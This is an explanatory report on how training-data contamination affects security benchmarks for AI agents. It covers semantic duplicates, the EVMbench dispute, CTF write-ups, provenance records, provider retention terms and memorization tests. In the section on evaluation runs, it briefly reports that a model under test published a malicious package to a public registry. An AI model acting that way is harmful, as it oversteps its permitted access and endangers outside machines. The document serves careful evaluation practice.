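Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters on the confirmed pairs. The best one, OpenAI's search for shared 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A combination of code-clone detectors caught 0.2% of the MBPP pairs. In the model releases the researchers reviewed, every filtering method that developers named works by matching text, although Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 without explaining it.

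Developers also can't filter out a test they don't know about. If the invoicing company has kept its list of 40 flaws private, developers can't have searched their training data for descriptions of those flaws.

An evaluator can use the same method on a smaller scale by writing a short description of each flaw, embedding it and comparing it with the collected documents and an open training corpus. A judge model can then sort the closest matches for a person to read. If the flaws are confidential, both models should run on the evaluator's own machines. The study's embedding model is open, and the researchers also trained two open models as judges. About 97% of the pairs these judges flagged were duplicates according to the training labels, but the judges missed 11% of the duplicates for MBPP and 16% for CodeForces. They were trained to compare programming tasks, so an evaluator would have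 to validate them again before using them on descriptions of flaws.

### How rewritten items affected scores

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on data with a realistic proportion of semantic duplicates to test whether the duplicates raise scores. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were real duplicates. This gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or about four duplicates of any given item per 10,000 training examples. The team applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

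They took 125 of the mysteries and generated four new versions of each, changing the story and some of the clues but keeping the reasoning that leads to the murderer. They mixed these 500 versions with 9,500 ordinary examples and trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on the mixture. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 ordinary examples.

The researchers then tested the models on another 125 mysteries, no versions of which they had added to the training data. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates outscored the comparison models by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Training on exact copies gave no significant advantage over training on rewritten versions on these mysteries. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. There was no gap after five passes, and the later gap was partly due to the comparison model's score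 falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The researchers call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 didn't improve on TrueDetective, a different set of mysteries, but it scored only about 28% on it in their tests, and guessing would give 24%. A benchmark on which the model scores so close to chance is a poor test of whether it has learned something general.

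Training on text that was merely similar to the test items did not clearly help. In a separate experiment, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR before further training and 86–88% after training on rewritten mysteries. After training on the closest non-duplicate passages in the corpus, it scored 68.6% or 65.3%, depending on the dataset. However, these passages were not very similar to the mysteries, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The same experiment with MBPP, where closer passages exist, also produced no clear gain.

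The effect of real duplicates varied between benchmarks. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered the score by more than eight points. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the benchmark, though its developers have since removed those copies. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score by 7.2 points on other MBPP exercises and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark.

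None of the four benchmarks tests security, and the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so it is an inference that a large model would gain in the same way from rewritten descriptions of software flaws. The frequency of the rewritten text in the training data is another reason for caution. Beginners' exercises exist in many versions, while the invoicing company's release notes might occur a few times in a corpus of billions of documents. The rate in the experiment is closer to what one would expect for a common type of flaw, such as a missing ownership check, which many tutorials explain.

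The gains on mysteries without duplicates suggest that a model trained on public descriptions of some of an application's flaws may also get better at finding the others. It might learn how the company names its endpoints, or which check its developers tend to forget. Excluding the described flaws from the score would not remove that advantage.

### Published audit reports and the EVMbench dispute

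A full audit report is close to an answer key, and at least one prominent security benchmark, EVMbench, takes most of the flaws in its tasks from such reports. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026. It tests how well agents can find flaws in smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money), repair them, or exploit them on a simulated blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says the flaws come from 40 audits, mostly open competitions between independent auditors, and that those in the exploit tasks are "historical and publicly documented".

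Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, argued that the leading models had probably trained on the audit reports. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in August 2025. EVMbench blocks web access so that models can't look up the reports during the evaluation. Some of its files also contain a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers find the files and exclude them from future training data. Neither measure helps if a model has already trained on the reports.

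Both OpenZeppelin and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the dispute. OpenZeppelin sells audits that AI agents might partly replace, and its post ends by announcing its own AI security work. OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark ranks. OpenAI lists several limitations of EVMbench, but not training-data contamination, and neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have published a reply. OpenZeppelin counts 120 flaws, while OpenAI's announcement gives 117 and doesn't explain the difference.

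The dates support OpenZeppelin's argument. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) found in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that about 36 of the 40 audited repositories predate August 2025. Most of the reports were therefore available before the later cutoffs, and developers probably collected them. The dates can't show that a model learned or used the findings, and OpenZeppelin concedes that a model exposed to them might not identify a flaw immediately. The best agent in the original evaluation found only 45.6% of the flaws, so it had not memorized the whole set in a form it could use.

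A model that remembered a report could be much better at exploiting the flaw it describes. In an experiment in the original EVMbench paper, explicit hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 attacks on real contracts that happened after every model in the study was released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, while the best score on EVMbench's own tasks was 47.5%. If the EVMbench scores had come mainly from memorized reports, we would expect the newer flaws to be harder to detect. But the two sets differ in other ways. Each attack exploited a single severe flaw, whereas EVMbench repositories often contain several flaws. All or nearly all the agents detected six of the 22 flaws, and those six were of well-known types.

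No agent completed any of the attacks in 110 agent-incident pairs. The conditions were stricter than in EVMbench, such as having to make a profit on a copy of the real blockchain without any hints, so this failure is weak evidence of contamination. The result also applies to models released by February 2026, not current ones. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm.

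The models in the study were trained before any analyses of the 22 attacks were published. But the study's claim that the incidents are free of contamination may not hold for the contracts themselves, which must have been in use before the attacks and may share code with older contracts. Models trained since then may also have the analyses in their training data.

OpenZeppelin also criticized the quality of the answers. Its researchers examined the audits dated after August 2025, where memorization is least likely, and found four supposedly severe flaws that, they argue, can't be exploited as described. According to one finding, a user could cancel the same order twice and receive two refunds. OpenZeppelin says the first cancellation erases the order owner's address, so a check rejects the second. OpenAI, however, says it made sure the flaws in its repair tasks were exploitable.

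All four disputed findings concern software for Tempo, a payments blockchain. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions custom tasks from unreleased contracts, which are presumably the Tempo tasks. If OpenZeppelin is right, some of the tasks with the lowest risk of contamination had wrong answers. An evaluator who relies on unpublished flaws should expect this problem, because few outsiders have had a chance to check them. The 40 invoicing flaws need an independent review for the same reason.

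### Write-ups as deliberate training data

Some developers deliberately train models on derived material, such as the write-ups that contestants often publish after a CTF competition to explain how they solved the challenges. He et al. list a model called Cipher, whose developers trained it on 300 write-ups of challenges from the hacking practice site HackTheBox. It has seven billion parameters and reportedly matched a version of Llama 3 ten times its size.

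Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 challenges that agents can attempt and collected 8,361 write-ups, of which 252 matched a total of 150 challenges. They deleted the flags from the matching write-ups and gave models the remaining text as hints. Across six models, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. If all 49 extra solutions came from the 150 challenges with write-ups, the hints led to new solutions for about a third of those challenges.

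The researchers selected 486 successful runs, some with hints and some without, removed the write-up text and trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on the runs. They had already excluded challenges that appear in the three benchmarks they used for testing. The largest model's average score on those benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, and each of the two smaller models gained 5.6 points. These gains come from training on solved challenges in general, so they don't measure how much the write-ups contributed.

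Cyber-Zero, an earlier project, used write-ups to generate 9,464 simulated solutions without running the challenges. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the largest Cyber-Zero model, also built on Qwen3, reached 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 points. It did slightly better than CTF-Dojo but was trained on about 19 times as many examples.

These models improved on challenges outside their training set, which is evidence of a more general skill at CTF challenges. The same training would be contamination if an evaluator used one of the training challenges as a supposedly held-out target.

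This kind of training is also hard to trace. A run from CTF-Dojo contains the agent's commands and reasoning but not the write-up that guided it. The researchers checked a fifth of the runs to make sure the agents had not paraphrased their hints. An evaluator who searched the training data for the write-up's text would therefore find nothing, even though the write-up helped produce the solution. An evaluator should treat any challenge with a published write-up as possible training material, which is one reason to compare scores on old challenges with scores on live ones.

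### The 12 described flaws in the invoicing application

The evaluator tests the version of the invoicing application that the company's reviewers examined, which contains all 40 flaws. The company has since repaired some of them. It never published the review, but its release notes are public. The search finds descriptions of 12 of the flaws, all published before the tested model's training cutoff.

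| Public description | Flaws | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes that name the repaired endpoint | 5 | Location |
| A release note that also mentions a missing permission check | 1 | Location and type |
| Advisories from the maintainers of libraries | 3 | Location and type |
| A notice to customers about the invoice export | 1 | Location, type and most of the exploit |
| Support threads that explain how to reproduce a billing error | 2 | Location, type and exploit |

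Knowing only where a vulnerability is can help a model greatly when the application has 400,000 lines of first-party code. One of the release notes reads "Fixed an issue in /credit-notes/apply", which narrows the search to perhaps a few hundred lines. A model that had memorized the note could focus on that code, but it would still have to find the missing check. A model that had memorized the support threads would have much less left to find.

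The code inventory traced nine flaws to a public source, including the three library flaws. The other nine of the 12 descriptions concern flaws that the inventory did not trace. Together, the two searches connect 18 of the 40 flaws to public material (9 + 12 − 3) and leave 22 with no known public source.

Subtracting all 18 described flaws from the score would be a mistake, because the model may have found some of them without using the descriptions. The model may also have seen descriptions of the other 22, since the search can't reach help pages behind a login or a developer's private training data. Before the agent runs, the evaluator records the exact wording and date of each of the 12 descriptions in the inventory, in order to compare results for described and undescribed flaws later.

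## Recording where the target came from and who has had access to it

The invoicing application could have reached a training corpus in ways that a search of public sources will not reveal. For example, a developer may have pasted part of the code into an AI assistant, or a testing firm may have sent the whole repository to a model provider. To find such events, the evaluator has to ask the people who handled the code and keep a provenance record, which is a dated account of where the target's parts came from and which people and services had access to them.

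Each entry should give the date, the files and version involved, the people or services that received them, and the supporting evidence. The evaluator should keep logged information separate from people's recollections.

### What a missing entry is worth

An entry can establish that a route into training data existed. If the host's log shows that a repository was public in September 2024, anyone could have copied it that month. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that the target stayed out of training data, because the company may have no record of a leak, and most developers don't publish their training data for others to check.

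How much a clean record should reassure an evaluator depends on how likely it was to catch a leak. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 10% chance that the first-party code reached some training corpus, and thinks the record would reveal 60% of such leaks. If the record turns out to be clean, the remaining probability is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

If the record would reveal 95% of leaks, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.6%. Nobody can measure these inputs precisely, but a record compiled from memory in an afternoon deserves less trust than one built from logs and interviews, and neither brings the probability to zero.

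Dates can sometimes rule out exposure entirely. If a programmer wrote a faulty function in March 2026 and the model's developer had finished training the model in January, the model can't have trained on that function. This argument requires good evidence for both dates. It also requires the exact version of the model, since a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. It applies only to that function, so the model may still have trained on a semantic duplicate.

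### Where the parts came from

| Entry | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Which components the build contained, and in which versions | Most copied snippets, and who has read the first-party code |
| Commit history | The order of the changes and the name attached to each | Reliable dates, and where the author found the code |
| File hash | That two files are identical | Which file came first, and copies with even a small change |
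| Signed build attestation | Which source and build service produced the program | Who else has a copy of the source |
| Licence | The terms on which someone may use a component | Whether everyone obeyed those terms |
| Contractor's statement | Which files the contractor says they received, and what they did with them | Copies the contractor forgot or did not mention |
| Log of AI-written code | Which tool, plan and model wrote a passage, and when | Any public code that the tool reproduced |

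The two main formats for a software bill of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP. Both can record each component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash. SPDX can also record that a passage within a file came from elsewhere, and CycloneDX can record which public component a modified copy descends from and what the company changed. Tools that generate these lists from package managers can't detect this information, so someone usually has to add it by hand.

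Git, the usual system for storing code history, computes each commit's identifier from the commit's content, its stated date and the identifier of the commit before it. Changing an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of all later ones. The dates are easy to falsify, because Git takes them from the author's computer. To prove that the history existed by a certain day, the company can have an independent timestamping service sign the latest identifier.

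The evaluator should use the version history to find the commit that introduced each flaw, since a flaw may be years older than its discovery. Dozono and colleagues lacked this information in their study of the closed-source product Teamscale and a set of open-source projects. For each flaw, they had only a commit from some point between its introduction and its repair. They therefore could not rule out that some of the open-source flaws reported after a model's training cutoff had been in public code before it. A company with a complete private history can often date a flaw more precisely by testing older versions for it.

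Build attestations link the source code to the program that the agent attacks. The in-toto framework defines a format for signed claims about a file, which is identified by its hash. SLSA, a set of supply-chain security standards, specifies a statement of this kind that can record a build's source commit, build service and dependencies. A signature from the build service is good evidence that the program came from the version the company's reviewers examined. It doesn't show that the source code stayed secret, because a company can produce a valid attestation for a build from a leaked repository.

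A log of AI-written code belongs in the record of who has had access to the target, as well as the record of where the target came from. An assistant usually needs to read the surrounding code before it can write a new function, so the session that produced the function also sent part of the application to the assistant's provider.

### Who could read the code

The record of human access starts with repository permissions. It should list every account that could read the code, with start and end dates, and every change between private and public visibility. This includes accounts that have since lost access, because their owners may still have copies. The company should also export the download logs, which show who copied the repository, because hosts often delete old logs.

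Past testers need their own entries because a penetration tester or auditor may have received the source code, the findings or both, and may have analysed them with an AI tool that the company never approved. Customers may need entries too, since Dozono and colleagues note that vendors of closed-source software often share security information with some of their customers.

For public pages, the record should give the dates when each page appeared, changed and disappeared. The company's web server logs may also show visits from crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. A request under the name GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, is evidence that the crawler fetched a page. The evidence is stronger if the request came from one of OpenAI's published network addresses, because anyone can put that name on a request. Some AI companies also run separate crawlers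 for search, and a visit from one of those is weaker evidence of collection for training.

A developer may have collected the page even if the company's server log shows no crawler visits. A content delivery network may have served the page from its own copy, so the request never reached the company's server. A crawler can also hide its identity or find the text on another site.

### Terms for coding assistants

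Whether a coding session could be used for training depends on the plan, the settings and the date. The table lists the defaults from GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Data usage*.

| Service | Individual plans | Business plans and API |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+: training from 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise: no training |
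| ChatGPT and Codex | Training unless the user opts out | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Claude and Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max: training if the user's setting allows it | Team, Enterprise and API: no training unless the customer opts in |

GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on what Copilot receives while someone works in one. In a separate announcement, GitHub says these inputs include code snippets, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub excludes sessions in enterprise-owned repositories. It may share the data with Microsoft and its other affiliates, but not with outside model providers for their own training.

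Opting out of GitHub's programme stops only future collection. The record should therefore include the date of any change to the setting, because a screenshot showing that training is off today is weak evidence that it was off during a session last May.

Opting out of training in ChatGPT doesn't cover everything a tester might send to OpenAI. Codex has a separate control for training on full environments, which the ChatGPT setting doesn't change. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Organizations that use the API can choose to share evaluation data, inputs and outputs with OpenAI, either for the whole organization or for a single project. An evaluator who knows only that a tester used the API can't tell whether sharing was on.

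Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use prompts from unpaid services to develop its machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers could read them. Google promised not to use prompts from paid services to improve its products. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid terms even when they paid nothing. These terms took effect in May 2024 and may have changed since, so the evaluator should save a copy of the terms in force on the day of each session.

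A product name that suggests business use is also poor evidence that customers' content is kept out of training. An archived version of the terms for Google's *Gemini Enterprise* lets Google use Starter Edition customers' content to develop its machine-learning technologies. These customers have to opt out to keep their future submissions from training Google's generative models.

Some organizations restrict which Copilot plans their staff may use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars personal plans for the university's code unless the user has disabled training and obtained written approval. These approvals would be useful in a provenance record. The rule alone is weak evidence that code stayed out of training data, because employees can break it without telling anyone.

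### Retention and its exceptions

Even if a provider doesn't train on a prompt at first, how long it keeps the prompt matters, because it could train on the stored copy later or the copy could leak. Anthropic keeps consumer Claude Code data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps business customers' data. *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users of Claude Code. *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain prompts and responses by default, except with certain models. The two statements may cover different services, but an evaluator whose claim depends on the retention period should confirm it with Anthropic in writing.

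OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default and can keep them longer for legal or safety reasons. Files and evaluation jobs stored on its platform remain until the customer deletes them. Both companies also offer eligible customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after processing them.

A provider may keep data from a run even when the customer has a contract for zero data retention, so the record should list the model and every feature the run used. Anthropic customers with such a contract can use features it doesn't cover, such as running code in Anthropic's containers, which keep data for up to 30 days. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception. Some services on OpenAI's platform can also store data when the customer has turned on zero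 retention.

Security tests are especially likely to trigger another exception to zero data retention, because automated misuse monitors may flag a test that repeatedly asks a model to attack software. Anthropic may keep the contents of a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero data retention. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

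OpenAI is also building automated monitoring that works across many requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. This should mean fewer people can read the target, but it may also leave an encrypted copy after the run. The company should record where that copy is and when someone deletes it.

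The record may depend on Claude Code's session transcripts, which can show exactly which files the assistant read. Claude Code stores these on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so the company should copy them before they are deleted. Some organizations can also retrieve transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for reviewing employees' use of Claude that keeps them for six years by default.

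### Evaluation runs

Every evaluation that sends the target to a hosted model gives another company access to it. In the Teamscale study, Dozono and colleagues sent the files changed by the company's fixes to the official APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With five models and one request for each of the 35 flaws, they made at least 175 requests.

The providers therefore received a small part of Teamscale, but that part contained the flaws. An engineer who later read only those requests would know roughly where in the product to look for the flaws.

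The researchers write that the dataset "is guaranteed to not be included in LLM training data". Their evidence is that the source is closed and that the vendors were under contract with CQSE, the company that makes Teamscale. The requests couldn't have contaminated the five models in the study, since the developers had already trained them. For later models, the guarantee also depends on whether the contracts forbade training on the requests, which account settings applied and whether the vendors kept their promises. A contract is a good reason to expect that they did, because a breach would expose them to legal claims, but "guaranteed" is too strong for something that outsiders can't check.

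An SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the test environment, the network access the agent actually had, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the evaluator stored the logs. It is intended for containment, so that if an evaluator discovers a faulty configuration months later, customers can learn whether it affected their runs. The same record would also help with training-data contamination if the evaluator added the account, the applicable terms, the data-sharing setting and the files sent.

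Network access matters because an agent can publish material as well as look it up. The commentary describes a 2026 case in which a model under test published a malicious package to a public registry and outside machines ran it. An agent with the same access could upload part of a closed application to a public site, even if the model provider obeyed its no-training terms.

The commentary also recommends a contractual right to have past runs traced. A company that commissions a test could then ask, a year later, which accounts and models handled its code. Without that right, the company depends on the evaluator's goodwill and on logs that may no longer exist.

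### What the model's developer discloses

The company's record covers only where the target came from and who has had access to it. The evaluator also needs information from the developer of the model under test about whether the target entered the training data.

The most common disclosure is the training cutoff, usually given as a month. Some developers publish two dates, one for when the model's reliable knowledge ends and a later one for when its training data ends. The later date is safer to compare with the target's history. A cutoff doesn't show what the developer collected before that date, and later training rounds may have added small amounts of newer material.

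The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers must name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily (for most developers, the top 10% by amount of content scraped). They must also give the latest date of data collection and state whether they trained on users' interactions with their services.

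Such a summary can confirm that a developer trained on data from a large code host, or on prompts from a product that the invoicing company's programmers used, but it won't list individual files. The company's help site would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, so its absence from the list would be very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it.

An evaluator can also search for the target in open corpora, such as The Stack v2 or the published training data of an open model. If an open model's complete training corpus is published, finding no match in it is fairly strong evidence that the model never trained on an exact copy. If a commercial model's training data is undisclosed, a match in an open corpus shows that someone collected the material and that the developer could have obtained it too. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the commercial model didn't train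 on the target.

The evaluator can also ask the developer for a signed statement that identifies the model version, the datasets and training rounds the developer searched, the search method, and what the search found. This is more useful than a statement such as "We don't train on API data", which only describes a policy. To avoid giving the developer the code, the evaluator can supply hashes of the files. Hashes find only exact copies, though, and sending descriptions of the flaws for a broader search would create the exposure the evaluator wants to avoid.

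A specific signed statement from the developer is useful because the developer may face legal consequences if it is false. But the developer usually benefits from a high score, and outsiders can't repeat the search, so the evaluator should report the statement as the developer's claim.

### The AgentSeal audit of SWE-bench Pro

One public audit, of SWE-bench Pro, tried to trace contamination using only information about the target. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can fix bugs and add features in real software. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described it as contamination-resistant and made of code that models had not yet seen. Its public tasks come from open-source projects, many of them under licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Commercial developers were expected to avoid training on such projects.

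*AgentSeal*, a forum post by the makers of a benchmark-auditing tool of the same name, describes their test of that idea. The post is not peer-reviewed, and it promotes their own tool. They argue that a licence is a legal barrier but doesn't stop code from spreading through forks, course projects, datasets and copies inside other software.

Their useful contribution is to separate four kinds of evidence.

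- Public availability: the solution or the hidden tests appear somewhere public.
- Corpus membership: the material appears in a corpus or an index of one.
- Timing: the public copy existed before the model's cutoff.
- Memorization: the model's behaviour indicates that it remembers the material.

The first two correspond to availability and collection in the five-link chain. Timing shows whether training on the copy was possible, and memorization is evidence of learning. The audit has results only for availability and corpus membership, because the dates needed for the timing check were missing and the tool doesn't test models.

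For 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%), text from the official solution appeared in a repository other than the original. According to the post, this should not be called a contamination rate, because the copies have no dates and some may come from people who built tools around the benchmark after its release. The original projects are also public, and about 75% of the solutions were visible on their main branches. For 148 tasks (20%), the hidden test code was public in the project's record of the change. A model that had learned those tests could write code that passes them without understanding the requirement.

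The evidence of corpus membership covers far fewer tasks. Twelve tasks (1.6%) had content that matched an index supplied with the tool. The audit also checked the source repositories against The Stack v2 using a Bloom filter, a compact index that can wrongly report a match but never misses an item that was added to it. The post reports that 76 source repositories matched. This can't be right as written, since the public tasks come from only 11 repositories. The figure may count tasks instead.

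Even a correct match would show only that the repository was in The Stack v2. That corpus comes from a 2023 snapshot, so it can't contain a solution written in 2024. Commercial developers may have used newer copies, but the audit provides no evidence about their data.

The post acknowledges most of these limits and doesn't claim that any model memorized a task. Its figures are best read as a list of tasks to investigate. They also don't show whether the tasks are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken for other reasons.

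### Three entries for the invoicing application

Suppose that interviews and logs produce three entries for the invoicing application.

| Date | Event | Code involved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 September 2024 | A contractor kept a public fork on a code host | The invoice-import module and its history | The host's visibility log and the contractor's statement |
| 9–13 February 2026 | A testing firm ran an agent through a provider's API under no-training terms | All the first-party code | The contract, the saved terms, the account settings and the run logs |
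| 12 May 2026 | A developer used a personal Copilot Pro account with training left on | The file behind /credit-notes/apply | The developer's statement and a transcript of the session |

The fork was public for three weeks, so anyone could access the module during that time. The module contains the unsafe XML setting, a flaw that the code inventory had already linked to public security guides. The fork is a much more specific exposure because it made the faulty code itself public. If the evaluator found a file from the fork in an open corpus, that would show that the file was collected into that corpus, but not that the developer of the tested model used it. If the search found nothing, the fork might still be in a private corpus.

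The API test also shows that the code was available, but only to one provider. It exposed far more code than the fork did, including the 22 flaws with no known public source. The next link is collection, and the no-training terms are evidence against it. The saved settings also show that nobody had switched on data sharing. The evaluator can reasonably treat this route as unlikely, but the company can no longer say that its code has never left its control.

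The Copilot session shows that the target was available to GitHub. Collection is plausible but not proven, because the terms allowed GitHub to use the session and the repository was not enterprise-owned. If the model under test comes from a developer outside GitHub's corporate family, GitHub's terms rule out this route into its training data. If GitHub or Microsoft developed the model, the evaluator has to ask whether any training took place after 12 May.

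The transcript can also show whether the session described the flaw alongside the faulty code or only contained the code. The session described the flaw if the developer asked Copilot why a customer could use the same credit note twice, but not if the developer only asked it to tidy up the file.

None of the three entries is evidence for the last two links, learning and use, which depend on the model's behaviour. The evaluator's own run of the agent on the application becomes a fourth entry, and the next evaluator will need to know what the agent sent during that run and to whom.

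## Testing whether a model already knows the target

The evaluator has to test the model to find out whether it learned anything from the material that the searches and the provenance record turned up. Researchers often skip this step. In *Chasing Shadows*, 15 reviewers judged that 47 of 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 contained or probably contained data leakage, such as test items in the training data. Only ten of the 47 discussed the problem. In the study's own controlled experiment, leaked test items raised scores.

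Some tests require only questioning the model, while others require access to the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text, its internal activations or a complete log of the evaluation run. When questioning the model, the evaluator should use the exact version being evaluated and switch off web access and other tools so that the model can't look up the answer.

### Asking for details that the prompt doesn't reveal

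The simplest test is to ask the model for a fact it could know only from having seen the target or a description of it. For an invoicing application, the evaluator might give the application's name, explain that customers can apply credit notes in it, and ask which file contains the code for this or what the database table is called. The evaluator should not mention the flaw in the question, because the question goes to the model's provider.

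A correct answer may be a guess. Many web frameworks prescribe where files go, so a model can often work out a path like "controllers/credit_notes_controller" without having seen the application. Models also give confident answers when they know nothing. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, 8 of 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks reported an incorrect flag on at least one challenge, and switching to a stronger model did not eliminate the problem.

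The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model guesses correctly. One control is to have a developer lay out the files and tables of an imaginary application in the same framework, then ask the model the same questions about it and score the answers against that layout. Another is to ask about a popular open-source application that the model was almost certainly trained on. If the model can't name that application's files either, the questions are a poor way to elicit what it knows, and its failure on the target is little evidence that it doesn't know the target.

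If the model correctly answers 6 of 40 questions about the invoicing application and 5 of 40 about the invented one, guessing could explain nearly all of its correct answers. The evaluator should still read the six answers about the invoicing application, because one correct name that nobody would guess, such as a table called "crn_settle_v2", is better evidence that the model knows the application than several conventional names.

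CTF challenges allow a stricter version of this test. *Reveree* (2026), a study of how well models reverse-engineer software, gave models the description of each challenge but not the program, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, an educational competition, and a partial match, meaning at least four consecutive characters in common with the flag, for 25.9%. GPT-5 and Codex produced no exact flags but had partial matches for 25.9% and 18.5%. On challenges from another collection, NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag, and none had partial matches for more than 3.3% of the challenges.

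The picoCTF percentages are all consistent with a set of 27 challenges, which would mean Opus 4.7 reproduced only two flags. Even two exact flags are hard to explain without memorization. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because picoCTF flags often contain words related to the challenge and a model could guess four characters from the description. Asking the model for the flags of newly written challenges would show how often such guesses succeed.

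### Completing half-shown text

In a completion test, the evaluator shows the model the first half of a function or document and asks for the rest. This gives the model more context than a question does, but it sends part of the real text to the provider. The evaluator should add each prompt to the provenance record.

*Chasing Shadows* used this method on seven models in its PrimeVul experiment and found no matches. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 100 commits and gave each model the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the commit message. They then did the same with 100 functions. A Jaccard similarity of 75% between the words counted as a match.

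That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that remembered half of the missing text would fail to reach it. If a completion has the right length and no repeated words, about 71% of the hidden words must be correct when the comparison includes the half that the model received, and about 86% when it covers only the hidden half.

Commercial models may also fail to reproduce text they have memorized, because their developers train them not to recite it. To check for this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, and it still reproduced none. If the test messages were among the 1,000, the model failed to reproduce text it had just been trained on, so the method would miss a lot of real exposure. If they were not, the result suggests that the model wasn't withholding text it had memorized earlier. In either case, the study goes too far in calling its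 findings strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. The seven models are also old or small by current standards, so the findings can't be applied to newer ones.

*VEX-Bench* ran a completion test on more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its 75 cases come from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project with a written explanation. The test used the 19 pull requests that predated the models' knowledge cutoffs, had a human author, and were long and distinctive enough to test. Each model tried to continue all 19.

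The 38 attempts produced one exact match, a continuation of ten tokens. The matching text was the pull request's title, which the prompt had already given and the pull request repeated. Another 31 attempts didn't match, and the remaining six, all by GPT-5.5, were refusals or empty replies. The evaluator should not count a refusal as a failure to remember, because a model may refuse because it recognizes the text. Excluding those six replies leaves only 12 informative answers from GPT-5.5, none of which matched.

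The researchers also read the pull requests for all 75 cases. Only three of the pull requests discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the label the benchmark's annotators later assigned. A model that had memorized every pull request would still have to work out nearly all the answers. This check required no access to a model, and it arguably supports the benchmark better than the completion test.

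Completion tests need controls too. Evaluators can use a well-known function from a popular library to confirm that the prompt elicits memorized code. They can use functions written after the model's training ended to measure how often it correctly completes code it hasn't seen. A capable model can finish a short, conventional function without having seen it, so evaluators should choose functions with unusual names, constants or comments.

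### What a series of failures rules out

Suppose the evaluator picks 100 functions at random from the invoicing application's first-party code, and the model reproduces none of them. Let *p* be the share of all first-party functions that the model would reproduce if the evaluator asked in the same way. The probability of no matches in 100 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the evaluator sets this probability to 5%:

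p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

With 95% confidence, the model can reproduce fewer than about 3% of the functions. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. Smaller tests rule out much less. The 19 failures by Claude Opus 4.6 in *VEX-Bench* give an upper limit of about 15%, and GPT-5.5's 12 give about 22%.

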